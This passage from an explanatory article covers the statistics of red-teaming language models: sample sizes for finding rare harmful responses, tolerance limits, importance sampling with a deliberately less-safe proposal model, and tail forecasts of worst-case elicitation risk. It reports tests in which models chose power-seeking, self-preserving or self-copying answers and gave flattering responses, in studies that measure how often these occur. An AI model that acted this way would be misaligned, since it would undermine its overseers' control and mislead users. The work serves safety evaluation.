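Missing the response in 1,000 attempts is also weak evidence that it doesn't exist. That result is 90% as likely if the response exists as if it doesn't, so a team that began with even odds should still put the probability that it exists at about 47%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, comparing a given harm rate with half that rate. If a team can make at most 100,000 independent attempts and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even finding no harmful responses can't halve the odds in favour of the higher rate.

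Language models do produce responses this rare. Angell and colleagues found requests for which harmful responses appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, and warn that small samples can create "a false sense of security".

### Why repeated campaigns can agree and still mislead

If a team repeats a whole campaign and gets a similar worst score, that is only weak evidence that the score is reliable, because the maxima of normal samples of the same size tend to be close to each other. Balakrishnan and colleagues' approximation puts the standard deviation of the maximum of 1,000 independent normal scores at 0.35σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. In a SAS simulation of 5,000 such samples with σ = 1, half of the maxima fell between about 3.0 and 3.4, and all of them between 2.3 and 5.2.

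The maximum varies even less between larger campaigns, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.25σ for a million scores. *A Sharp Lower-tail Bound for Gaussian Maxima* (2018) uses the fact that the variance of the maximum shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by log n. *Concentration inequalities for order statistics* (2012) derives an explicit upper bound of the same order for the variance of the largest absolute value.

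If the catastrophic response is added and occurs once in 10,000 attempts, two campaigns of 1,000 attempts have an 82% chance of both missing it. When they do, their maxima typically differ by half a standard deviation or less, about as much as they would if the response did not exist. Yet the rare response raises the expected maximum of a 1,000-attempt campaign from 3.24 to 3.88. The true standard deviation of the maximum is about 2.0, nearly six times the estimate from two campaigns that both miss the response, because one campaign in ten has a maximum of 10.

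Agreement between campaigns mostly measures how much the ordinary scores vary. For finding a rare response, ten independent campaigns of 1,000 attempts are exactly as good as one campaign of 10,000, and all ten miss this response 37% of the time. If one campaign does find it, the team still has to avoid discarding the result as an outlier.

A team also cannot safely stop when its worst score stops rising. Suppose it makes 1,000 independent attempts and then another 1,000 from the same distribution. If ties are impossible, the highest of the 2,000 scores is equally likely to be in either half, so there is a 50% chance that the second half produces no new maximum, whether the tail is thin or heavy. For normal scores, this doubling raises the expected maximum by 0.2σ, which is less than the maximum ordinarily varies between campaigns.

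### Using the formula to reject small budgets

The formula is most useful when the scale has no upper limit and the team knows σ from a source other than the campaign's own scores. The team can then use it to rule out campaigns that are too small. If the score that worries the team is 5σ above the mean, the expected maximum can't reach it with fewer than about 268,000 attempts. A team planning 10,000 attempts can conclude that the campaign is inadequate before starting it, because the expected maximum will be at most 4.29σ above the mean. Rearranging the same kind of attempts, or making them more or less dependent, doesn't change this limit. The team would have to raise the mean or the spread of the scores, for instance by finding more dangerous prompts.

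Overestimating σ is harmless for this purpose. If the team uses 1.2 when the true value is 1, the formula requires fewer attempts than it would with the true value, so the team rejects fewer budgets, but each rejection is still correct. Underestimating σ can lead the team to reject a budget that is large enough.

With independent attempts, the team can also make the test stricter by including δ. Each attempt reaches μ + t with a probability of at most exp(−t²/2σ²). For a campaign to contain such a score with probability 1 − δ, it therefore needs approximately

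n ≥ log(1/δ) × exp(t²/2σ²).

For the 4σ target and δ = 0.05, this condition rules out every budget below about 8,900 attempts, instead of only those below 2,981. Meeting it is still necessary but not sufficient, since normally distributed scores require 95,000 attempts.

The design of a scale sometimes provides a value for σ. Suppose a judge checks each response against 100 yes-or-no items, and the harm score is the number of items met. If the items are independent, their variance proxies add, as Rigollet and Hütter prove for sums of independent sub-Gaussian variables. Each item contributes at most 1/4, so σ² is at most 25 and σ is at most 5. If the average score is 30, reaching an expected maximum of 60 would take at least exp(18), or about 66 million, attempts.

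But the items are unlikely to be independent, because a refusal meets almost none of them and a fully compliant response may meet most of them. Without independence, the team can rely only on Hoeffding's lemma for a score between 0 and 100, which gives σ = 50. With that σ, the minimum number of attempts falls from 66 million to two.

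## How many attempts does it take without assuming a tail shape?

A team can rarely know the variance proxy of its scores, and knowing only their range gives a minimum of eight attempts or fewer. The team avoids both problems if it defines its target by how rare it is instead of how high it scores.

Suppose the team wants at least one response from the worst 1%. An independent attempt misses this group with probability 0.99, so n attempts all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. For the worst fraction p, the chance of including at least one such response is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 1 − δ when

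n ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

| Worst fraction p | Attempts for a 95% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small p and δ = 0.05, about 3/p attempts are needed. This count does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so it is the same for normal and Laplace tails. Unlike exp(t²/2σ²), it is also sufficient. For example, 299 independent attempts give at least a 95% chance of sampling the worst 1% at least once, while 298 are slightly too few.

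On a scale with only a few steps, there may be no score that exactly 1% of responses reach or exceed. The same number of attempts is still enough if the team aims for the 0.99 quantile, because at least 1% of responses score at or above it.

However, the attempts must be independent. If the team sends one prompt 299 times under greedy decoding, its chance of seeing the worst 1% stays at 1%.

### Wilks's tolerance limits

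Engineers call this calculation Wilks's method. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, traces it to Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control. Shewhart asked for limits that would contain a stated share of a factory's output with a stated confidence. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that values from the sorted sample could serve as such limits, whatever the distribution.

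The proof replaces each score s with its population rank F(s), the fraction of all responses that score s or less. If scores vary continuously and X is the score of a random response, F(X) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the largest of n independent values of F(X) is at most β with probability βⁿ. So F(Mₙ), the fraction of all responses that score no higher than the campaign's highest score, has the same distribution for every continuous F. Setting β = 1 − p gives the count in the table.

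The German company GRS began using the method in simulations of reactor accidents at the end of the 1980s, and much of the nuclear industry followed. In the simplest version, an engineer runs a simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and takes the largest value of some safety quantity. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of all possible runs would give a value no higher than that one. The design passes if this largest value is below the regulatory limit.

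The largest of 59 values is a cautious upper limit for the 95th percentile, but a poor estimate of it, because a limit that is too low no more than 5% of the time is nearly always too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the method on a normal variable, whose 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The largest of 59 values averaged 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, about 41% too high.

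Larger samples allow a less extreme value to serve as the limit. The r-th largest score works if the campaign has at least a 95% chance of including r or more responses from the worst fraction p. Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, plotted the solutions for samples up to 500. For the 95th percentile, 153 runs are enough to use the fourth-largest value, which averaged 1.99 in Hallee and Metzroth's test. They recommended this version for their own laboratory's safety calculations.

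In the invented campaign of 1,000 attempts, the fifth-largest score, 0.5, can serve as a 95% upper limit for the 99th percentile. To bound this percentile, a team should therefore ignore the four higher scores, including the maximum of 0.75.

### When no attempt is harmful

The same arithmetic can start from a finished campaign. None of the 1,000 invented attempts scored 1. If a fraction p of all responses did so, a campaign of this size would miss them with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. In general, the 1 − δ upper limit on the rate of something that never appeared in n independent attempts is

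1 − δ^(1/n).

With δ = 0.05, this is close to 3/n, because −log 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound in a medical journal in 1983. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the exact limit is 0.57%, or one in 174, if none of the prompts produces a harmful response.

The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934), which also covers campaigns that do find harmful responses. Its upper limit is the harm rate at which a campaign would have only a δ chance of finding as few harmful responses as it did. Three of the invented attempts scored 0.75 or more, so the observed rate is 0.3% and the 95% upper limit is 0.77%.

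A two-sided interval divides the 5% chance of error between a lower and an upper limit. Kaur calculates one for Anthropic's Claude 2, whose model card reported that four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. The interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts, so the upper limit is more than nine times the lower one.

The 95% means that if the true harm rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one in 20 independent runs of 520 prompts would find no harm. One such run does not make it 95% probable that the rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand.

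### What the count leaves out

A count based on rarity doesn't show how bad the rare responses are. With 299 attempts, the team probably has a response from the worst 1%, but that response is equally likely to fall anywhere in that 1%.

In the earlier example, a model's scores are normal except that one attempt in 10,000 scores 10 above the mean. The worst 1% of its responses begins only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 100 of those responses is catastrophic. A campaign of 299 attempts has a 95% chance of including a response from the worst 1% but only a 3% chance of including a catastrophic one. The 95% chance would be the same for a model with no catastrophic responses.

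A team that runs 29,956 attempts has a 95% chance of finding the catastrophic response, but it would choose that number only if it already had a reason to worry about responses that occur once in 10,000 attempts. The size of the deployment can be a reason. If the model will face 10 million prompts of the same kind, the team may care about a response that occurs once in 10 million. A 95% chance of seeing that response takes about 30 million attempts, three times the number of prompts in the deployment.

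The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the prompts were drawn from. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. But without an assumption linking the benchmark distribution to the one in deployment, a clean benchmark result puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment.

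### How far a clean result should shift belief

A team often wants to know whether a new model is safer than some reference level. Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the harm rate is p, and that it is rp, where r is less than 1 and usually one half. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

For 520 prompts, with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77. A team that started with even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%.

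This standard takes more prompts than the simple count because the safer model may also give a harmful response. Suppose the two rates are 1% and 0.5%. The chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful response is 5% at the higher rate and only 22% at the lower one. A clean result therefore cuts the odds that the model has the higher rate rather than the lower one by a factor of 4.5. Cutting them by a factor of 20 takes 595 clean prompts, almost twice as many.

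Kaur's two theorems concern a fixed ceiling, N_max, on the number of independent trials that a team can afford. If the odds must fall to a fraction τ of their starting value, the boundary is at a harm rate of approximately

p_min = −log τ / (N_max × (1 − r)).

A feasible number of clean trials is enough if the harm rate is above this rate, but not if it is below, however varied the prompts are. With r = 1/2, a tenfold reduction in the odds takes 458 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, about 4,600 at 0.1% and 46,000 at 0.01%. If the ceiling is 100,000 prompts, the boundary for a tenfold reduction is a harm rate of 4.6 in 100,000.

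The result depends heavily on the chosen ceiling of 100,000 trials. Angell and colleagues scored 3.13 million responses from each of five small models. Those responses came from only 313 prompts, so they are not 3.13 million independent samples of prompts. A team that could run 3.13 million independent trials would have a boundary 31 times lower. But for a large model with expert human judges, 100,000 trials may be far too many to run.

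Kaur points out that the boundary also depends on the scoring rule. A judge that flags borderline responses raises the measured harm rate, which reduces the number of prompts needed. In the invented campaign, 0.3% of responses scored at least 0.75 and 2% scored at least 0.5. If these were the true rates, a 95% chance of finding at least one such response would take 998 attempts with the higher cutoff and 149 with the lower. The lower cutoff is useful only if the team cares about responses that score 0.5.

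The next table gives the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful output in n independent trials. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability.

| True harm rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

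A benchmark of 520 prompts would therefore miss a harm rate of 0.1% more often than not. The 59.4% "false certification" figure is the chance of a clean result for a model known to have that harm rate. It is not the chance that a clean result is wrong, which also depends on how many models have such a rate.

Kaur uses these calculations to defend benchmarks as well as to criticise them. When a harm rate of 1% is compared with half that rate, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and a model with half that rate would produce between two and three. A clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14, and a single harmful output cuts them by a factor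 of about 7. When a rate of 0.1% is compared with half that rate, a single harmful output favours the higher rate and provides more evidence than a clean result does.

### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur also calculated the statistical power of eight evaluation suites to compare two models, meaning the chance that a test detects a real difference between them. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions. AdvBench reaches 22.6%. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Seeing at least one harmful response from a model with a 1% harm rate takes far fewer prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 needed for a 95% chance of doing so.

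The audit used no model outputs. Kaur used only each suite's size and assumed the same harm rates for all eight, even though the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges these limits, describes the assumed rates as "defensible rather than authoritative" and calls the mathematics elementary. The power figures are best read as properties of sample sizes. They can't establish whether a particular suite is large enough for a particular harm, because that depends on a harm rate that Kaur did not measure.

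### Getting by with fewer samples

All these counts assume that the team samples directly from the model it is testing. Angell and colleagues looked for a more efficient way to measure the elicitation probability of a single prompt, which can be tiny but not zero. When they drew 10,000 direct samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests. The ranking of models also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B overtook Qwen2.5-7B in the number of requests that produced harm only after about 1,000 samples per request.

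Even 10,000 direct samples give only a rough estimate of a small probability. If ten of them are harmful, the estimate is 0.1%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. If none are harmful, the upper limit is 0.03%, so a million repeats of the same request could still produce hundreds of harmful responses.

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, one in which the rare event is common, and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues take their samples from a proposal model, which is a deliberately less safe version of the target model. For k responses x₁, …, x_k to one prompt, the estimated elicitation probability is

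(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P_target(xᵢ) / P_proposal(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise, and the two probabilities are those of the same response under each model. A harmful response that the proposal model gives 5,000 times as often as the target counts as only 1/5,000. In the average over many samples, P_proposal cancels, which leaves the total probability of harmful responses under the target. The estimate is therefore correct on average, provided that the proposal model can produce every harmful response that the target can.

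Suppose the target responds harmfully once in 10,000 samples and the proposal model does so half the time. In the ideal case, every harmful response has the same weight, 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 proposal samples are harmful, so the estimate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of that value. A direct sample of 500 responses would usually contain no harmful ones, and direct sampling would need about five million responses to reach the same precision.

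Real savings are much smaller than in this ideal case because the weights vary from response to response. Angell and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 proposal samples gave estimates that generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples, 10 to 20 times as many. They also used the method on leading but harmless questions to estimate how often two models' responses contained flattery or made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer fault.

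These tests can't verify the smallest estimates. The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful response. For the request to Phi-4 with an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion, direct sampling would need about 600 billion samples to have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

A poor proposal model can also lead to an estimate that is too low, with no visible sign of the error. Suppose half of the target's harmful responses are of a kind that the proposal model produces only once in a million samples. Then 500 proposal samples will almost certainly contain none of them, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the rare run where one does appear, its large weight will raise the estimate to about 1,000 times the true value. The estimate is right on average, but a team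 that runs the procedure once will almost always get one that is too low. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it does need a proposal model that covers the kinds of harmful responses the target produces.

It also needs access to the model's weights to make the less safe version and, in this implementation, to compute the probability of each response under the two models. Developers have that access, but an outside team that can only send prompts and read responses still needs as many attempts as direct sampling requires.

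### Predicting the worst of the prompts not yet tried

Importance sampling reduces the number of responses per prompt, not the number of prompts. To extend their measurements to new prompts, Angell and colleagues use the formula for the maximum of independent draws, with elicitation probabilities in place of harm scores. If F(τ) is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

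1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Here τ is a level of elicitation probability, not Kaur's evidence threshold. The formula is exact for independent prompts from the same distribution. But F is unknown, so they estimate it by the fraction of evaluated prompts whose elicitation probability is at or below τ.

A test of this method used a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70%. The predictions were close at several values of τ. The test was easier than a real deployment because each request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, so nearly every request in the second group also had rewordings in the first. A new kind of request in deployment would have no such rewordings to predict from.

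The empirical F also becomes unreliable near the worst case. If one of the roughly 2,300 evaluated prompts exceeds a fixed τ, the formula gives a 90% chance that at least one of 5,400 new prompts will exceed it. But a single exceedance is compatible with a wide range of true rates, so the 95% interval for that chance runs from about 6% to almost 100%.

Above the largest observed value, the empirical F equals 1, so 1 − F(τ)ⁿ is zero for every n. The formula therefore predicts that no new prompt will be worse than the worst one already evaluated, however large the deployment. In this experiment, the second group held 70% of the 7,725 rewordings, so it had a 70% chance of containing the most dangerous one, but the empirical formula would have put the chance of exceeding the evaluation maximum at zero.

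If m evaluated prompts and n new ones are independent draws from one distribution without ties, the evaluated set contains the worst of them all with probability m/(m + n), whatever the shape of the distribution's tail. For a 95% probability, m must be 19 times n. A deployment of 10 million prompts would therefore require 190 million evaluated prompts, each with its own accurately measured elicitation probability. Forecasting from a smaller set requires a tail assumption like the one Jones and colleagues take from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima.

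## Do measured harm scores follow the square-root-of-log law?

Growth in proportion to √(log n) is only one possible assumption about how the worst score rises, and extreme value theory supplies others. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is the analogue for maxima of the central limit theorem. It concerns the maximum of n i.i.d. scores, shifted and rescaled by amounts that may depend on n. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum converges as n grows, and the limit isn't a single point, the limit must be one of three types. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper about sampling a model repeatedly and keeping the best answer, lists them in an appendix: the Weibull type, which arises when scores approach a hard upper limit, the Fréchet type, which arises from power-law tails, and the Gumbel type.

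Normal and exponential tails both lead to the Gumbel type, but their maxima grow at different rates, so knowing the type isn't enough to determine whether the worst score grows like √(log n).

### Four growth laws

The rate of growth follows from the level that one score in n exceeds. For an exponential tail, the probability of exceeding t is exp(−t), which equals 1/n at t = log n. For a power-law tail with tail index α, it is t^(−α), which equals 1/n at t = n^(1/α).

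| Tail | Growth of the maximum | Expected maximum, n = 1,000 | Expected maximum, n = 1,000,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (uniform from 0 to 1) | levels off | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| Standard normal | √(log n) | 3.24 | 4.86 | 1.5 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | log n | 7.49 | 14.39 | 1.9 |
| Power law with α = 2 | √n | 56 | 1,772 | 32 |

A power-law tail is easy to tell from a normal or exponential one. Normal and exponential tails are much harder to tell apart, because a team has to estimate the location and spread of its scores from the data. Suppose the scores are normal, and the team fits log n growth to the expected maxima at 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, which are 3.24 and 3.85. Each further factor of ten then adds 0.61, so the fit predicts 5.07 for a million attempts, while the true value is 4.86. The difference of 0.21 is smaller than the standard deviation of the maximum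 of a million normal scores, which is about 0.25. The team therefore could not tell which law was right even after a million attempts.

### The same attempts on another scale

Rescaling the scores with an increasing function, such as the logarithm, preserves their order, so the worst attempt stays the worst. But it can change the growth law, so the same campaign can follow different laws on different scales. If a score X has an exponential tail, its maximum grows like log n, and the maximum of √X grows like √(log n). The score exp(X/2) has a power-law tail with α = 2, and 1 − exp(−X) is uniform between 0 and 1, so its maximum levels off.

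In fact, any continuous score becomes exactly normal if each value is replaced by the normal value of the same rank. The question of whether harm scores follow the square-root-of-log law therefore has an answer only for a particular score on a particular scale. (The sample sizes based on rarity avoid this problem because they use only ranks.)

The choice of scale for harm is largely a convention, since the definition of harm doesn't specify one. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving from 0.9 to 0.99 is a much smaller step than moving from 0.5 to 0.9. On the logit scale, log(s/(1 − s)), it is a slightly larger step, because 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become 0, 2.2 and 4.6.

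### Toxicity classifiers

Researchers have reported maxima of graded scores for years, under the name expected maximum toxicity. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes the language model Gopher, defines it as the largest toxicity score one can expect in 25 generated samples, each scored from 0 to 1 by a classifier. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) also reports it for several models but interprets it as the highest score a model could reach, which is a different quantity. Testing a growth law takes at least three sample sizes when the location and spread of the scores are unknown, so a maximum at a single size can't reveal one.

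More informative evidence comes from fitting the tail itself. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had four open-weight models complete 30,000 sentence openings each, and scored the completions with the toxicity classifier Detoxify. The standard method keeps only the scores above a high threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses:

P(S − u > y | S > u) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ).

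Here s sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with index 1/ξ, a negative ξ gives a hard upper limit, and ξ = 0 gives the exponential tail exp(−y/s).

The estimates of ξ ranged from 0.91 to 1.21 with Detoxify's scores on their original 0-to-1 scale and the threshold at the 95th percentile. A ξ of 1 or more implies an infinite average score, which is impossible when scores can't exceed 1. A goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four fits. For Mistral-Nemo, the model with the highest estimate, moving the threshold to the 99th percentile changed ξ from 1.21 to −1.01. Its scores were clustered near the maximum of 1, with 14% of those above the threshold exceeding 0.9.

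Zhou then converted the same scores to the logit scale. At the 99th percentile, all four fits passed the test, with ξ between −0.18 and 0.00, so the apparent power law had come from the original scale.

Zhou describes these tails as light, with ξ near zero, and they may be normal. A normal tail approaches ξ = 0 slowly, and above its 99th percentile it resembles a generalised Pareto tail with ξ of about −0.11. All four of Zhou's 95% intervals include −0.11, and only two include zero, so these toxicity scores are compatible with √(log n) growth on the logit scale.

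This is weak evidence for the law, because each fit uses only about 300 scores. Each model's estimates also varied across thresholds, with a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.19. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each. By the same formula, distinguishing one model's ξ of −0.1 from zero takes about 785 such scores, or 78,500 prompts if the threshold is the 99th percentile.

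In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, and all the fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Scanning several thresholds also produced one apparent difference between two models at the 97th percentile, but it failed Zhou's check for stability at neighbouring thresholds. A second score, based on how improbable each completion was under another model, didn't fit a generalised Pareto distribution at any threshold tested.

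### A straight line through ten scores

Jones and colleagues studied elicitation probabilities instead of the harm scores of single responses. An elicitation probability p varies continuously even when no sampled response is harmful, so it contains information about prompts that have so far failed. Jones and colleagues convert it to an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.001 gives ψ = −1.93, 0.01 gives −1.53 and 0.5 gives 0.37.

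Their main assumption is that the tail of ψ is exponential. If S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts with a higher score, then log S(ψ) = aψ + b for large ψ, with a negative. They estimate a and b by least squares from the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

−(log n + b)/a,

which grows in proportion to log n. In terms of the original probabilities, −log p falls as a power of n.

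They give two reasons to expect a straight line. The first is an analogy with training, where a model's average loss falls roughly in a straight line as computing power rises, with both on log scales. Drawing more prompts and keeping the best is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar pattern. The second is that the maxima of many distributions converge to the Gumbel type, which has an exponential tail.

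The second reason is weaker than it looks, because normal scores also belong to the Gumbel type and their log S curves downwards. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) lists normal tails among those that break the straight-line assumption. Far enough out, a normal tail is nearly straight over any fixed range, such as from one prompt in n to one in 100n. But the theorem does not specify how large n must be, and ten scores from an evaluation set of 1,000 may not be nearly far enough out.

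Jones and colleagues compare their method with a baseline that assumes ψ is normally distributed, with the mean and standard deviation of all the evaluation scores. They call this baseline log-normal because −log p is log-normal when ψ is normal. Under this baseline the highest ψ grows like √(log n), so the comparison seems to test the square-root-of-log law directly.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Between these thresholds, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −log p by 2/3. At one prompt in 100,000, −log p is therefore 4.6 × (2/3)² = 2.05, so the forecast is exp(−2.05), or about 0.13.

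A normal tail through the same two points gives a lower forecast. The two thresholds lie 2.33 and 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, and one value in 100,000 lies more than 4.26 standard deviations above it. Moving from 2.33 to 3.09 raised ψ by 0.41, so moving from 3.09 to 4.26 raises it by 0.62, to −0.90, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.085.

| Rarity of the prompt | Straight line | Normal tail |
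|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.085 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5 at one in 100,000 and by less than 2 at one in a billion. They differ far more on how rare a given level of danger is. A prompt that succeeds at least half the time is one in 47 million under the straight line, but one in 72 billion under the normal tail. In a deployment of a billion prompts, that means about 20 such prompts under the straight line and probably none under the normal tail.

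### What the forecasts got right

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 prompts asking about it. Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities for four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

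The errors below are average absolute differences in log₁₀, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average error | 0.80 | 3.66 |

Behaviour frequency is the fraction of prompts with an elicitation probability above some threshold, from 0.1 to 0.9 in this experiment. Jones and colleagues forecast it when too few evaluation prompts had exceeded the threshold to measure it directly. The baseline's average error of 3.66 corresponds to a factor of about 4,600, compared with about six for the straight line. This gap is much wider than the one for worst-query risk, probably because a modest error in the tail's height produces a very large error in rarity, as in the worked forecast.

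The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The straight line's advantage also depended on the size of the evaluation set. With 100 evaluation prompts and 10,000 in deployment, the baseline did slightly better (an error of 2.10 against 2.15). With 1,000 evaluation prompts and the same deployment size, the straight line's error fell to 1.29, while the baseline's hardly changed. The ten highest scores are the top 10% of a set of 100 but the top 1% of a set of 1,000, where an exponential tail is a more plausible approximation.

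Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about whether an AI should seek power, preserve itself or copy itself elsewhere. The "prompts" were 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and p was the probability of choosing the misaligned answer. For single questions, the straight line had an average log error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. For scores that combined ten questions, the methods were close. The baseline had the smaller absolute error (0.06 against 0.07), and the straight line had the smaller log error (0.10 against 0.14).

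Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose, on a fixed budget, between a cheap attacking model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts picked the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

For worst-query risk with the 19 substances, p was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. A model can convey the same information in many other sentences, so this p can be far below the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues propose replacing such proxies with their importance-sampling estimates. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in them. The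 straight line's average log error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the evaluation set's worst prompt would remain the worst. They could not fit the baseline in this test because too many prompts had no successes.

### Tail shape or fitting window?

These results favour the straight line as a forecasting method, but they don't show that ψ has an exponential tail. The straight-line method assumes an exponential tail and uses the ten highest scores, while the baseline assumes a normal distribution and uses all the scores, so either difference could explain the results. Jones and colleagues present the baseline as a measure of the benefit of studying extreme quantiles instead of extrapolating from average behaviour, and that benefit concerns the choice of scores to fit.

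In the worked forecast, both tails passed through the same two points, so the gap between 0.13 and 0.085 came entirely from their shapes. Now suppose that the ψ scores of all prompts have a mean of −3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while the two tail thresholds stay the same. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores gives a forecast of about 0.012 at one prompt in 100,000. Fitting the normal to all the scores instead of the tail lowers its forecast by a factor of seven, from 0.085 to 0.012, whereas changing the tail's shape changed the forecast by a factor of 1.5.

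The shape matters more when the probabilities are tiny. If the two thresholds are 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹, the straight line gives 8.7 in a million at one prompt in 100,000, and the normal tail through the same points gives 1.7 in a million. These differ by 0.7 orders of magnitude, the same as the difference between the two methods' average errors for worst-query risk, so either cause could account for the reported advantage.

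Fitting a normal tail to the ten highest scores would distinguish the two explanations without new data, but Jones and colleagues do not report such a fit. Until someone does, their results are evidence against a single normal distribution for all the scores, but do not rule out √(log n) growth in the far tail.

The share of underestimates is also ambiguous, because the straight-line method is biased upwards. The method assumes that exactly one prompt in m + 1 exceeds the highest of m scores. The true fraction varies between evaluation sets, and its logarithm is on average lower than that of 1/(m + 1). This error and the way the method fits the line make the forecast rise too quickly.

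Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the size of this bias for scores with an exactly exponential tail. When the deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the expected maximum of a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one. By their formula, the multiple is 2.2 for a tenfold extrapolation and 9.6 for a thousandfold one. Jones and colleagues had noticed in their budget experiment that the forecasts were slightly too high, and more so over longer ranges. Some of the difference between 34% and 72% underestimates may therefore come from the bias instead of a better description of the tail. Forecasting too high is convenient for safety, but the bias isn't a dependable margin because its size depends on the length of the extrapolation.

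### Later tests

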